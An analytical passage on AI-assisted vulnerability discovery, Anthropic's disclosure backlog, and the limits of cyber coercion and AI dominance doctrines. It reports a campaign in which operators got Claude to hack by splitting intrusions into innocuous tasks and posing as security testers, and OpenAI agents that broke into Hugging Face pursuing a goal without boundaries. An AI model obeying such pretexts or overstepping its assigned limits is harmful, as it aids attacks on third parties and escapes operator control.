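| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries of a flaw came within a month of the first report. The true rediscovery rates are probably higher, because people rarely report a flaw that already has a patch and some projects keep poor records. For instance, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

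In the first version of the paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days seen in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws that the American government was keeping secret. They dropped this claim from the revised version because the public knows too little about which flaws the government holds. They also corrected their rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automatic testing software had filed some of the duplicate reports.

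The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. RAND compared one group's private collection with what later became public, while Herr and colleagues counted pairs of people who reported the same flaw to the software's maker. RAND's flaws were ones that skilled attackers had chosen to exploit, which may be harder to find. But RAND's sample is small, and outsiders can't check the result because the data are secret. Brown, an exploit seller at the company Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience the average was closer to one year.

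Of 100 secret flaws, 94 would still be unknown to the public after a year at RAND's rate, and 78 at the Android rate. Neither rate measures how many of those flaws rival spy agencies have found, which is what matters most to a government. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry about these agencies, which would not announce what they had found.

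### Does AI make rediscovery more likely?

Ablon gives two possible reasons why secret flaws last so long. Software may contain so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, or flaws may be so hard to find that few searchers succeed. Strong models make flaws easier to find but don't change how many there are. If two searchers each find 50 flaws at random in a program that contains 1,000, about 5 percent of each searcher's finds will match the other's. If the program contains only 100 flaws, about 50 percent will match.

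Developers train their AI models on much the same public code, so two models may look for flaws in the same places, which should increase the overlap in what they find. The overlap is probably smaller in unusual software. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that models work best on software resembling their training data, such as browsers, and worst on medical devices or industrial control systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could use a model to find flaws that general searches miss, and those flaws might still stay secret for years.

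The measurements from 2026 are rough. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 flaws from the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the security firm where Garrity works, says that in one earlier case AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

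By November the number of entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to about 1,670, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is about 23 percent of the 7,349 entries, slightly above the 2017 Android rate. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the timing of the jump may only reflect when it recorded the duplicates. Some of the duplicates may also be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

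Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. In response, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, starting in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company has little obvious reason to invent this trend, since the shorter deadline annoys the maintainers it depends on.

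### The backlog

By May 2026, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in software they build or maintain themselves. These companies can fix their own code without telling anyone, so most public evidence about repairs comes from Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures for reports and patches, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

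| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | no count | 202 | 217 |

In September, Garrity estimated that about a tenth of the findings had reached maintainers and 0.8 percent had been fixed, figures that were widely repeated. He based the second figure on the ledger. The dashboard's count doubles it to 1.6 percent. By November, 13 percent of the candidates had reached maintainers and 1.7 percent had a patch. The dashboard is probably closer to the truth, because VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. By either count, most of the flaws remain unfixed.

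The share is low partly because "candidate" is a broad term, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before any checks. By November, six outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2 percent of them real. But only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Anthropic and its contractors therefore know of about 4,100 real flaws that they have not passed on, though some of these will turn out to be duplicates.

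Each month between May and November, Anthropic's models produced about 2,800 candidate flaws, while maintainers received about 650 reports and patched about 100 flaws. In May Anthropic said repairs were slow because many reports were recent, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and others had too little time and asked the company to slow down. The first reason is weaker now, because reports from May are far past the 90-day deadline. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch in the spring, but that average excludes flaws that nobody patched. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

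Severity ratings depend on who gives them. The dashboard shows up to three for each flaw, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainers. By May, outside firms or Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with the rating for 62.4 percent. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Maintainers know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code in practice, which a model may misjudge from the code alone, but they might also play down flaws in their own work.

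The maintainers' judgement is the better guide to what secret flaws are worth to whoever holds them. VulnCheck has found evidence that attackers used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. This doesn't show that the rest are harmless, because the count excludes flaws Anthropic has not published and careful attackers leave little evidence.

### Free scans for open-source projects

Human review slows Anthropic's vulnerability reports, so the company sometimes skips that step when a maintainer asks, and by May it had sent out 1,129 unreviewed reports. In October it extended this practice with OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's strongest models to repeatedly scan the code of important open-source projects whose maintainers apply. According to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), maintainers receive the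 reports and proposed fixes directly.

This speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to sort real flaws from false alarms. By early November, curl's maintainers had published 34 of the service's reports. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet judged the other nine. Projects that have been audited less than curl may benefit more from the service. But a volunteer who spends an hour on each false alarm has less time to write patches.

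### A stock of secret flaws

Anthropic's unreported findings are the largest known collection of unpatched flaws held by one company. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has threatened anyone with them, but a government might keep such a collection on purpose. The following model shows how large a secret collection could get.

Suppose a holder knows N secret flaws and finds D more each month. Each month others rediscover a share r of the stock, and patches or rewritten code remove a share m. Next month's stock is then

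N + D − (r + m) × N.

The stock grows as long as D is larger than (r + m) × N, and it levels off at D / (r + m). In the first row of the table, r and m roughly match RAND's figures of 5.7 percent of flaws rediscovered in a year and an average life of 6.9 years. All the other numbers are invented, and every holder starts with a stock of zero.

| Case | D | r | m | Stock after a year | Stock in the long run |
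|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled team without AI | 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 11 | 83 |
| Only the holder has AI | 100 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1,124 | 8,333 |
| Rivals have equal models | 100 | 10% | 0.7% | 694 | 935 |
| Rivals have equal models, makers patch fast | 100 | 10% | 30% | 249 | 250 |
| The same, but few flaws remain to find | 10 | 10% | 30% | 25 | 25 |

If only one holder has the technology, it accumulates knowledge of secret flaws for years. When rivals catch up, it still knows of more of them than the team without AI, because it finds so many new ones. Its advantage falls below the pre-AI level only in the last case, where software makers patch quickly and the software is running out of flaws.

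A holder with a short lead doesn't have time to build the large stock in the second row. After five months alone, it has about 490 flaws. If rivals then get equal models and makers start patching as fast as in the fourth row, the stock falls to about 270 over the next five months, even though the holder keeps searching.

The size of the stock matters because the holder needs a flaw in software that a particular target uses. If flaws are spread at random over 1,000 products, a stock of 83 gives the holder an 8 percent chance of having one in any given product. The chance is 22 percent with 250 flaws and 61 percent with 935. Backing up a demand on a specific target is therefore much harder than attacking whoever happens to be vulnerable.

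The model treats a rediscovered flaw as lost. That is right for a holder that wants exclusive knowledge, but an attacker can keep using a flaw that a rival also knows until someone patches it. The model also leaves out theft. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and one of the flaws those tools exploited made the WannaCry worm possible. If a large secret stock of flaws leaks, attackers can use them against hospitals and companies in the holder's own country.

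### Who has to be told

The United States government reviews the flaws its agencies find through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, a board of agencies decides whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and law enforcement. The board also considers how likely others are to find the flaw, because one that criminals will soon find is a danger to Americans as well as a tool for the government. Herr and Schneier (2017) write in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that malicious actors can exploit the flaws the government uses if nobody patches them.

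Faster rediscovery should therefore make the board more likely to disclose flaws. In the stock model, a flaw whose chance of survival falls by 1.2 percent a month is worth keeping for a long operation, while one whose chance falls by 40 percent a month is hardly worth keeping at all. But the public cannot check whether the board has changed its decisions, because the government reveals little about the flaws it holds. The charter also allows exceptions where an agreement with a partner restricts what an agency may disclose. If a company shared flaws with an agency on condition of secrecy, the board might never weigh them in the usual way.

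China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, give the state early knowledge of flaws by requiring makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. They encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but do not require it. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Cary and Del Rosso traced how such reports can reach bodies that work with China's intelligence services.

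If Anthropic or another foreign finder reports a flaw to a Chinese maker, the maker must tell the ministry within two days, probably long before a patch exists. Not reporting it would leave the maker's customers, many of them outside China, exposed.

| Rule | Whose findings it covers | Who learns of the flaw | Can it stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Federal agencies | Other agencies, then the maker if the board agrees | Yes, if the board decides so |
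| China's 2021 rules | Makers of network products | The ministry, within 48 hours | The state can keep what it learns |
| Anthropic's policy from 2027 | Anthropic | The maker, then the public | For 30 days if serious, otherwise 45, with exceptions |

Anthropic wrote its disclosure policy itself and can change it. The policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers open-source software, and closed software that the company has permission to examine. CEPA says the company acts like a regulator in practice, since it sets the terms on which others learn of flaws. Schneier and Lie object that a private firm is deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure get defended first, and that people who depend on the rest had no say.

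A disclosure deadline is a small form of leverage, because the finder threatens to publish the flaw unless the maker acts. The formula for yielding applies here too, so a maker that doubts the threat can put off the repair. Anthropic has given makers some reason for doubt. Help Net Security reports that the company had still not published serious flaws after its own 90-day deadline had passed. Anthropic has now given the makers of the affected products 30 more days before it publishes.

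The shorter deadline makes the threat of publication stronger, but publication also hurts the software's users, who did nothing wrong. Anthropic has therefore kept exceptions. It will negotiate the timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that only a change to an internet standard can fix. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

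### Does more searching help attackers or defenders?

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the balance between offence and defence exists only between particular opponents, and depends on what each gains and what its operations cost. She rejects the sweeping claim, common among writers on strategy, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw while defenders must close them all. In her account, costs come mainly from the skill an organisation needs to manage complicated technology, and attackers succeed so often because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers usually have simpler goals. Causing precise physical damage is expensive. She estimates that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, very probably cost its makers much more than it cost Iran.

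Mass discovery of flaws fits her argument well. Attackers and defenders can now both find flaws with little effort, but a defender still has to check the report, write and test a patch, and persuade users to install it. Almost all of the backlog is this organisational work.

The models in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) suggest that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase favours attackers if total investment is low and defenders if it is high enough. In software, this happens because a program has a limited number of flaws. More searching at first gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed, but with enough searching, defenders find nearly everything the attackers do.

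Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. If the defender patches a share f of what it finds, the attacker can expect to have

20 × p × (1 − f × p)

usable flaws. A simple version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument sets f at 100 percent. The last column uses 12 percent, the share of Anthropic's reported open-source flaws that had a patch by November.

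| Chance of finding each flaw | All finds patched | 80% patched | 12% patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 16.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.0 | 17.6 |

If the defender patches every flaw it finds, the attacker does best when each side finds half of the flaws, and has none left to use when both find them all. If the defender patches only 12 percent, any improvement in both sides' searching helps the attacker. The turning point is at p = 1 / (2f), so better searching can help the defender only if it patches more than half of what it finds.

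The 12 percent was measured at one point in time, and some of those reports will still lead to patches. It also comes from projects run by volunteers, and companies that own their code do much better, as Mozilla did with Firefox. The same models may therefore already help defenders more than attackers when the target is a browser, but help attackers more when it is a small open-source library that thousands of products contain. The example also ignores the new flaws that new code keeps introducing.

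In the RUSI commentary *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan expects a dangerous transition followed by a new balance. Hacking tools such as Metasploit raised similar fears in the 2000s, which eased once serious defenders used them too. The comparison is reassuring for organisations with security staff, but less so for old equipment whose maker no longer issues patches, where better vulnerability discovery can only help attackers.

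Defenders can also get rid of flaws without finding them. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic study of 25 open-source projects that looked for code strangers could reach but had no need to. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, about 4,500 lines of experimental code were open to anyone who connected, although the feature they served was switched off by default. The maintainers' next release put about a fifth of the program's code out of reach of people who had not logged in. If a government had been saving a flaw in that code for an attack that required no login, it would have lost that use of the flaw even if nobody else had found it.

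## Whether the power to attack gives the power to coerce

A government that saves a software flaw for a future attack can use it to steal documents or break machinery, and can benefit from either even if the target doesn't give in to any demand. Coercion requires the target to change its conduct because it fears what the attacker will do next, and researchers who study hacking by states have found few clear examples of this.

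### Four uses of hacking

Spying is the most common use of hacking. A public dataset of 272 major cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 classifies 148 as espionage, 89 as disruption (such as blocking a website) and 35 as degradation, which damages the target's systems. Spies hope the target will notice nothing, so they normally make no demands.

Sabotage damages the target's equipment whatever its leaders decide. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke Iranian centrifuges and delayed Iran's nuclear program. Its makers never announced it, so Iran could not have stopped the damage by agreeing to a demand.

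An attacker can also enter a network now to disrupt it later, perhaps in a war. Hurel and Mott, in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, call this pre-positioning. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport organisations and stayed inside some of them for at least five years. China denies involvement.

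Coercion combines the ability to attack with a demand and a threat. It can aim to stop a target from acting (deterrence) or to make it act (compellence). One break-in can serve more than one purpose. If American officials find Chinese hackers in a water company's network, they may hesitate to go to war over Taiwan even though Beijing has made no threat, but they can also remove the hackers.

### Why cyber threats are hard to make

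*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017), the best-known sceptical argument, concludes that hacking has limited power to coerce by itself and is more useful alongside other kinds of pressure. *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) explains that any coercer must make a believable threat of harm worse than yielding, state clearly what it wants, and convince the target that the harm will not come if it complies. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet.

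Hacking makes most of these conditions harder to meet. An army can parade its missiles without weakening them, but an attacker who describes a planned break-in tells the defender where to look. The target may not know who is threatening it. Most attacks do limited damage that the target can reverse. Using an exploit to threaten someone may also mean losing the intelligence it was providing.

The preparation an attack requires also makes coercion harder. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) examines this preparation in detail to explain why hacking between rivals has rarely escalated, but the same limits apply to threats. An attacker first needs access to the particular network it wants to damage, and military systems and critical infrastructure often have no connection to the internet. Reaching them may take an agent on site or a tampered component.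 The paper cites an estimate from planners at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, that the first 90 percent of the work in an operation is finding and fixing on the target.

Hacking tools also work only against particular targets. A bomb can destroy a hangar or a factory, but the 2017 WannaCry worm mostly hit computers running Windows 7 and did nothing to up-to-date ones. The tools become unusable quickly too. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities rarely lasted six months, whereas a guided bomb stays usable for five to fifteen years. RAND's average for secret exploits is much longer, but it measures how long a flaw stays unknown to the public, and an attacker can lose access to a network long before the flaw becomes known.

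Lonergan and Poznansky think hacking is like other tools of coercion, which also often fail. President Obama's warning did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons, and years of sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear programme. Governments keep trying to coerce through hacking because the alternatives are worse and hacking lets them act without risking troops. Targets can see this too, so a threat to do something low-risk and deniable may persuade them that the coercer is unwilling to do anything riskier.

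### What past attacks obtained

The cases below include an extortion by criminals, which went better for the attackers than anything the suspected states tried.

| Target | Suspected attacker | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Hackers sympathetic to Russia | Implied: restore a Soviet war memorial to central Tallinn | The memorial stayed in a military cemetery |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | North Korea | Do not release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader | Sony cancelled the release, then put the film online and in some cinemas |
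| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Russia | None stated | Power returned within hours, and Ukraine kept its policies |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Criminals | A ransom | The company paid about $4.4 million, and the government later recovered about half |
| Albania, 2022 | Iran | Implied: stop sheltering an Iranian opposition group | Albania broke off relations with Iran, and the group stayed |

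Of the cases in the table, Sony comes closest to a success for a state, but it is a poor example of coercion by hacking. The intruders had already wiped the company's computers and published its emails by the time Sony gave way. It gave way after a message threatened violence against cinemas and after large chains refused to show the film. In *On Cyber Coercion*, Sharp (2017) uses the case to show how much officials and scholars disagree about whether hacking can coerce, partly because so much of the evidence is secret.

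After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, likens Russia's cyber campaign to the bombing of cities, which also aimed to wear down civilians' will and usually failed. The political scientist Robert Pape attributed the lasting appeal of bombing to pressure for easy answers to hard problems, which helps explain why governments persist with cyberattacks.

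Studies of many cases also find that cyber operations rarely coerce their targets. *Coercion and Cyberspace* (Gomez, 2018) reports that fewer than 5 percent of coercive cyber operations achieved their aims. *Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) examined operations from 2000 to 2014 and found that spying and disruption produced no visible short-term change in the target's behaviour. The few concessions usually followed American operations, often ones that damaged systems. The United States could also use sanctions and military power against the same targets, so hacking may have been only part of the pressure. A study from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, finds that cyber operations have not been particularly effective in achieving decisive outcomes.

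These counts probably understate success, because researchers can't count cases in which the target yields quietly. In an invented example, states make 100 threats and 20 succeed. If the public learns of a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, researchers will see 2 successes among 42 cases, or just under 5 percent. Secrecy could therefore make a true success rate of 20 percent look something like Gomez's figure. But it could not easily hide a tool that regularly forced governments into large public concessions, because people would still see the concessions.

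Extortion works better for criminals than for governments because criminals ask for less. Colonial Pipeline carried almost half the fuel used on the American east coast, so every day of closure cost the company and its customers far more than the ransom. The company could pay in private without changing any policy. Criminal gangs also have a reason to restore files after payment, since later victims will pay only if earlier ones got theirs back. Governments rarely make the same demand of enough targets to earn a reputation for keeping their word.

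The Colonial case also suggests that reversible damage can help an attacker coerce a victim, because a ransom is a payment for reversing the damage. Sceptics count it as a weakness of cyber threats that the damage is often reversible. But a state that had locked a rival's files could offer to unlock them in exchange for concessions, an option it would not have if it had destroyed a factory.

### Which obstacles AI removes

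AI helps most with proving that a threat is real. An attacker with only one way into a network loses it by showing it to the target, because the target can then close it. If a model can find many, the attacker can show one and keep the rest. War on the Rocks, an online journal on military affairs, has published a proposal for using zero-days to make threats, though the proposal acknowledges that most attacks don't rely on them.

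But once the attacker reveals one route, the target will search for the others before the deadline, and it may have a good model too. The table gives the chance that at least one of the remaining routes survives, if the target has the same independent chance of finding each.

| Routes left after the demonstration | Target finds 10% | Target finds 70% | Target finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
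| 1 | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 76% | 19% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 64% |

An attacker with four routes left can threaten a target that searches for them badly, but hardly one that searches well. Refusing a target access to a strong model therefore also makes it easier to threaten. Real routes are not independent, and a target can close many at once by disconnecting or rebuilding a system. A surviving route only gives the attacker a way in, and the attacker must still do damage that the target cares about.

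AI also shortens preparation. A model can explore a network unattended for hours, and the cost of trying thousands of targets is now low. It helps less with the targets that matter most in a crisis between states. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in British government tests early in 2026, models' performance fell sharply in work for which they had little training data, such as taking apart unfamiliar programs. Models are likely to have little training data on the control systems of a particular power station. AISI's Cooling Tower results suggest that later models have done better on simulated industrial networks, but nobody has published a test against the real equipment of a well-defended utility.

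Even if AI lets an attacker cause more disruption, the effects remain uncertain. A government that wants to black out a capital for exactly one day needs to know how the grid will respond, how quickly engineers will restore it and whether the failure will spread to a neighbouring country. More attempts raise the chance that something breaks, but they don't make it much easier to predict what will break.

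AI could make attacks harder or easier to attribute, depending on the type of model attackers use. When many groups run the same open-weight model, their work may look alike, so investigators lose some of the differences they now use to tell attackers apart. Anyone could then claim an attack to extort the victim, and the real attacker would have trouble proving responsibility. Attackers who use a closed model leave records with its developer, who may identify them faster than the victim could. A state that plans to make threats has reason to avoid its rivals' closed models, because their developers could expose the plan and cut off access.

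Controlled threats are harder to make with AI agents because the agents behave unpredictably. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI wrongly believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press descriptions of the models as "rogue". In their account, the models pursued their assigned goal by whatever route they found, and the operators had set no effective boundaries. A government's attack agents could do the same. If one shut down a hospital when its operators had threatened only a ministry's website, the target would already have suffered more than the threatened harm and would have less reason to bargain.

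Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued that danger which nobody fully controls can be useful. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". In a crisis between two states, either may back down for fear of losing control of events. This could apply to AI agents loose in a rival's networks, but only while the rival believes that yielding would remove the danger. If the agents might keep copies of themselves running after their operators call them off, the rival has little reason to concede.

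Using a cheap attack may also make a coercer's threats less credible. If leaders infer weak resolve from the choice of a cheap tool, as Lonergan and Poznansky suggest, they may infer even less resolve from an attack that cost a few thousand dollars and needed ten people.

### The espionage campaign of 2025 and what followed

The best-documented AI-run operation by a state was an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the roughly 30 targets.

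The operators built a system that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs that looked harmless individually, and gave them to several copies of Claude. They also told the model that they worked for real security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses and sorted stolen data largely by itself. In one example of a break-in, the model worked for one to four hours and a human spent two to ten minutes checking and approving its work.

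People chose the targets, when to move from reconnaissance to attack, and what to steal. A government using a controlled threat to coerce would need at least as many human decisions, so AI would save it labour, but people would still have to judge how much harm to do.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, some of them at valuable targets. The operators also had to weed out false results from the model, including passwords that did not work and public information presented as a discovery. A spy can discard a false report, but a coercer that relies on one to claim control of a rival's power grid loses credibility when the rival refuses to comply and the attack fails.

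The group apparently handed its access to other teams for longer operations, which suggests it wanted to gather intelligence. Anthropic doesn't mention any demands on the victims. Outsiders can check little of this account because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security firms normally share after an attack. Anthropic also can see only what people do with its own model.

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed a smaller operation that involved coercion. One criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The number of victims who paid is not publicly known.

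Evidence from 2026 shows wider misuse of AI but reveals little about coercion by states. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software, tags Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 with 37 numbered groups, though the tags do not show what a group did or whether it succeeded. In June a worm called Miasma spread through code that programmers share on GitHub. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI coding tools can pass such malicious code on to other programs without their users noticing. They observe that the AI-run campaigns known so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and software that nobody had updated. Most targets can fix these, which weakens any threat to exploit them.

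### The claim of decisive strategic advantage

Sceptics of cyber coercion study states that hack one another while remaining roughly as strong as before. Other writers consider what would happen if one state's AI moved so far ahead that ordinary bargaining no longer mattered.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought its holder might form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace the modern version of the argument through the writing of researchers and company leaders. They call it the dominance doctrine, and it runs as follows:

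1. AI systems take over most AI research, so progress speeds up and a small lead keeps growing.
2. The leader turns its better AI into weapons and defences that nobody else has, including far better hacking.
3. These can disable a rival's forces before it retaliates, even if it has nuclear weapons.
4. The leader keeps its own AI under control throughout.
5. It uses the threat of a disabling strike to stop all other AI programmes, or carries the strike out.

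The argument depends mostly on its first step, which explains how a lead of months could become permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of months could be decisive if AI research accelerated sharply. The short lags of 2026 cannot refute this, because they predate any such acceleration. An objector can still reply that rivals close behind would begin to accelerate at nearly the same time, and that a laggard might steal the leader's model partway through.

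In *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, might affect security. Their first problem is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws that its owner could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. They want governments to plan for this possibility but do not forecast it. Amadori and colleagues summarise it more broadly as disabling "retaliatory capabilities", but a state that can no longer retaliate by hacking may still be able to use its missiles.

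To neutralise a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to disable almost every weapon. Suppose the rival has 50 launchers and each separate attack has a 99 percent chance of working. The attacker then has only about a 60 percent chance of disabling all of them, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. If all the launchers shared a flaw, or the system that commands them had one, a single attack could disable everything. Nuclear states guard against this with fallbacks that do not depend on a network. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a safe containing a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which a hacker in another country cannot alter, with orders for the commander if the government has been destroyed.

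An attack on nuclear command could also provoke a launch. A government that suddenly lost contact with its forces might conclude that an attack had begun and launch whatever weapons it could still reach. The attacker would therefore need to be confident of success, which would be hard without a test, and a test would warn the target.

Aschenbrenner nonetheless claims that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. His case relies mainly on better sensors and missile defence, with robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Because this would take an industrial transformation, AI models' ability to hack simulated company networks is not much evidence for his claim, and doubts about cyber coercion do not refute it.

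Some people share the other expectations of the doctrine's supporters but reject the fourth step, control. Amadori and colleagues describe them as a second group, who expect equally fast progress but think humans would lose control of the resulting systems, so no state would win. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without letting one state prevail over the rest. The 2026 incidents cannot settle the first two groups' disagreement about whether people can control systems much more capable than today's.

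Even a state that passed the first four steps might have trouble using its lead. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the winner of such a race would remain stable at home. The winner would also need to convince others that it had an advantage they had never seen used, and revealing that advantage would give them a reason to strike early.

### Deterrence by sabotage

That incentive to strike early is the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. They argue that rivals would sabotage a state that tried to race ahead before it got that far, starting with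 spying and covert interference with its training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally to bombing.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a balance in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage their projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position because data centres are large, conspicuous and easy to damage. It recommends that governments make the balance more stable by spelling out what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and finding ways to verify one another's projects.

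The proposal depends on hacking threats that work, so the sceptics' objections apply to it too. A rival has to know when a project has gone too far, which satellite images cannot show. It also has to keep access to a closely guarded network for years, perhaps while the network is rebuilt several times. Damage to one data centre may only delay a developer that has copies of its model elsewhere. Open threats would also reveal which systems the developer needs to defend.

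The more a state values winning the race, the more reliable sabotage must be for the threat of it to deter that state. Say a state thinks its project has a 60 percent chance of success if nobody interferes, and that the project costs 20 units. If success is worth 100 units, a threat of sabotage makes the project not worth pursuing only if the sabotage has more than a two-thirds chance of working. If success is worth 1,000 units, that chance has to exceed about 97 percent. Past cyber operations give little reason to expect such reliability. This pushes a rival towards bombing, which is surer but much more likely to start a war.

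Supporters can answer that the saboteur need not succeed at the first attempt. A training run lasts months and needs thousands of chips to work together, so repeated small failures could slow it without destroying anything, and the developer might mistake them for ordinary faults. Covert sabotage can disrupt a program, as Stuxnet did, but it doesn't deter a rival that fails to notice it. A state that wants its rival to stop racing must at some point let the rival know who is causing the failures.

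Better hacking models would help a rival sabotage an AI project and help the developer defend it. Two states with nearly equal models can threaten each other's projects, so a balance of threats is most plausible when neither has a long lead. A state that fell far behind might be unable to hack the leader's networks when it most wanted to stop the leader, and would then have only missiles to threaten with.

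## Who would be most affected

Few states could take part in a contest of threats over AI projects, but AI hacking would still affect hospitals, small firms and most governments. How badly each group suffers depends on how exposed it is to attack, what alternatives it has if a developer or government denies it access to a model, and whether it has people who can fix the flaws a model finds.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that writing on AI and security applies to companies like Google, which employ strong security teams and adopt new defences quickly, but not to most others. They call organisations "trailing-edge" if they run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. For states, the fullest data come from the Center for a New American Security's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the August 2026 update of an index first published in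 April.

The table lists organisations before states because a state contains organisations of every kind. Each list runs from most to least affected. The ratings are judgements, and the last column gives the main evidence for them.

| Group | Exposure to attack | Substitute if refused access | Ability to repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, water and power companies with old equipment | High: repairs arrive late or never | Poor: they depend on suppliers to use a model for them | Poor: few staff, and machines that must keep running | Murphy and Stone |
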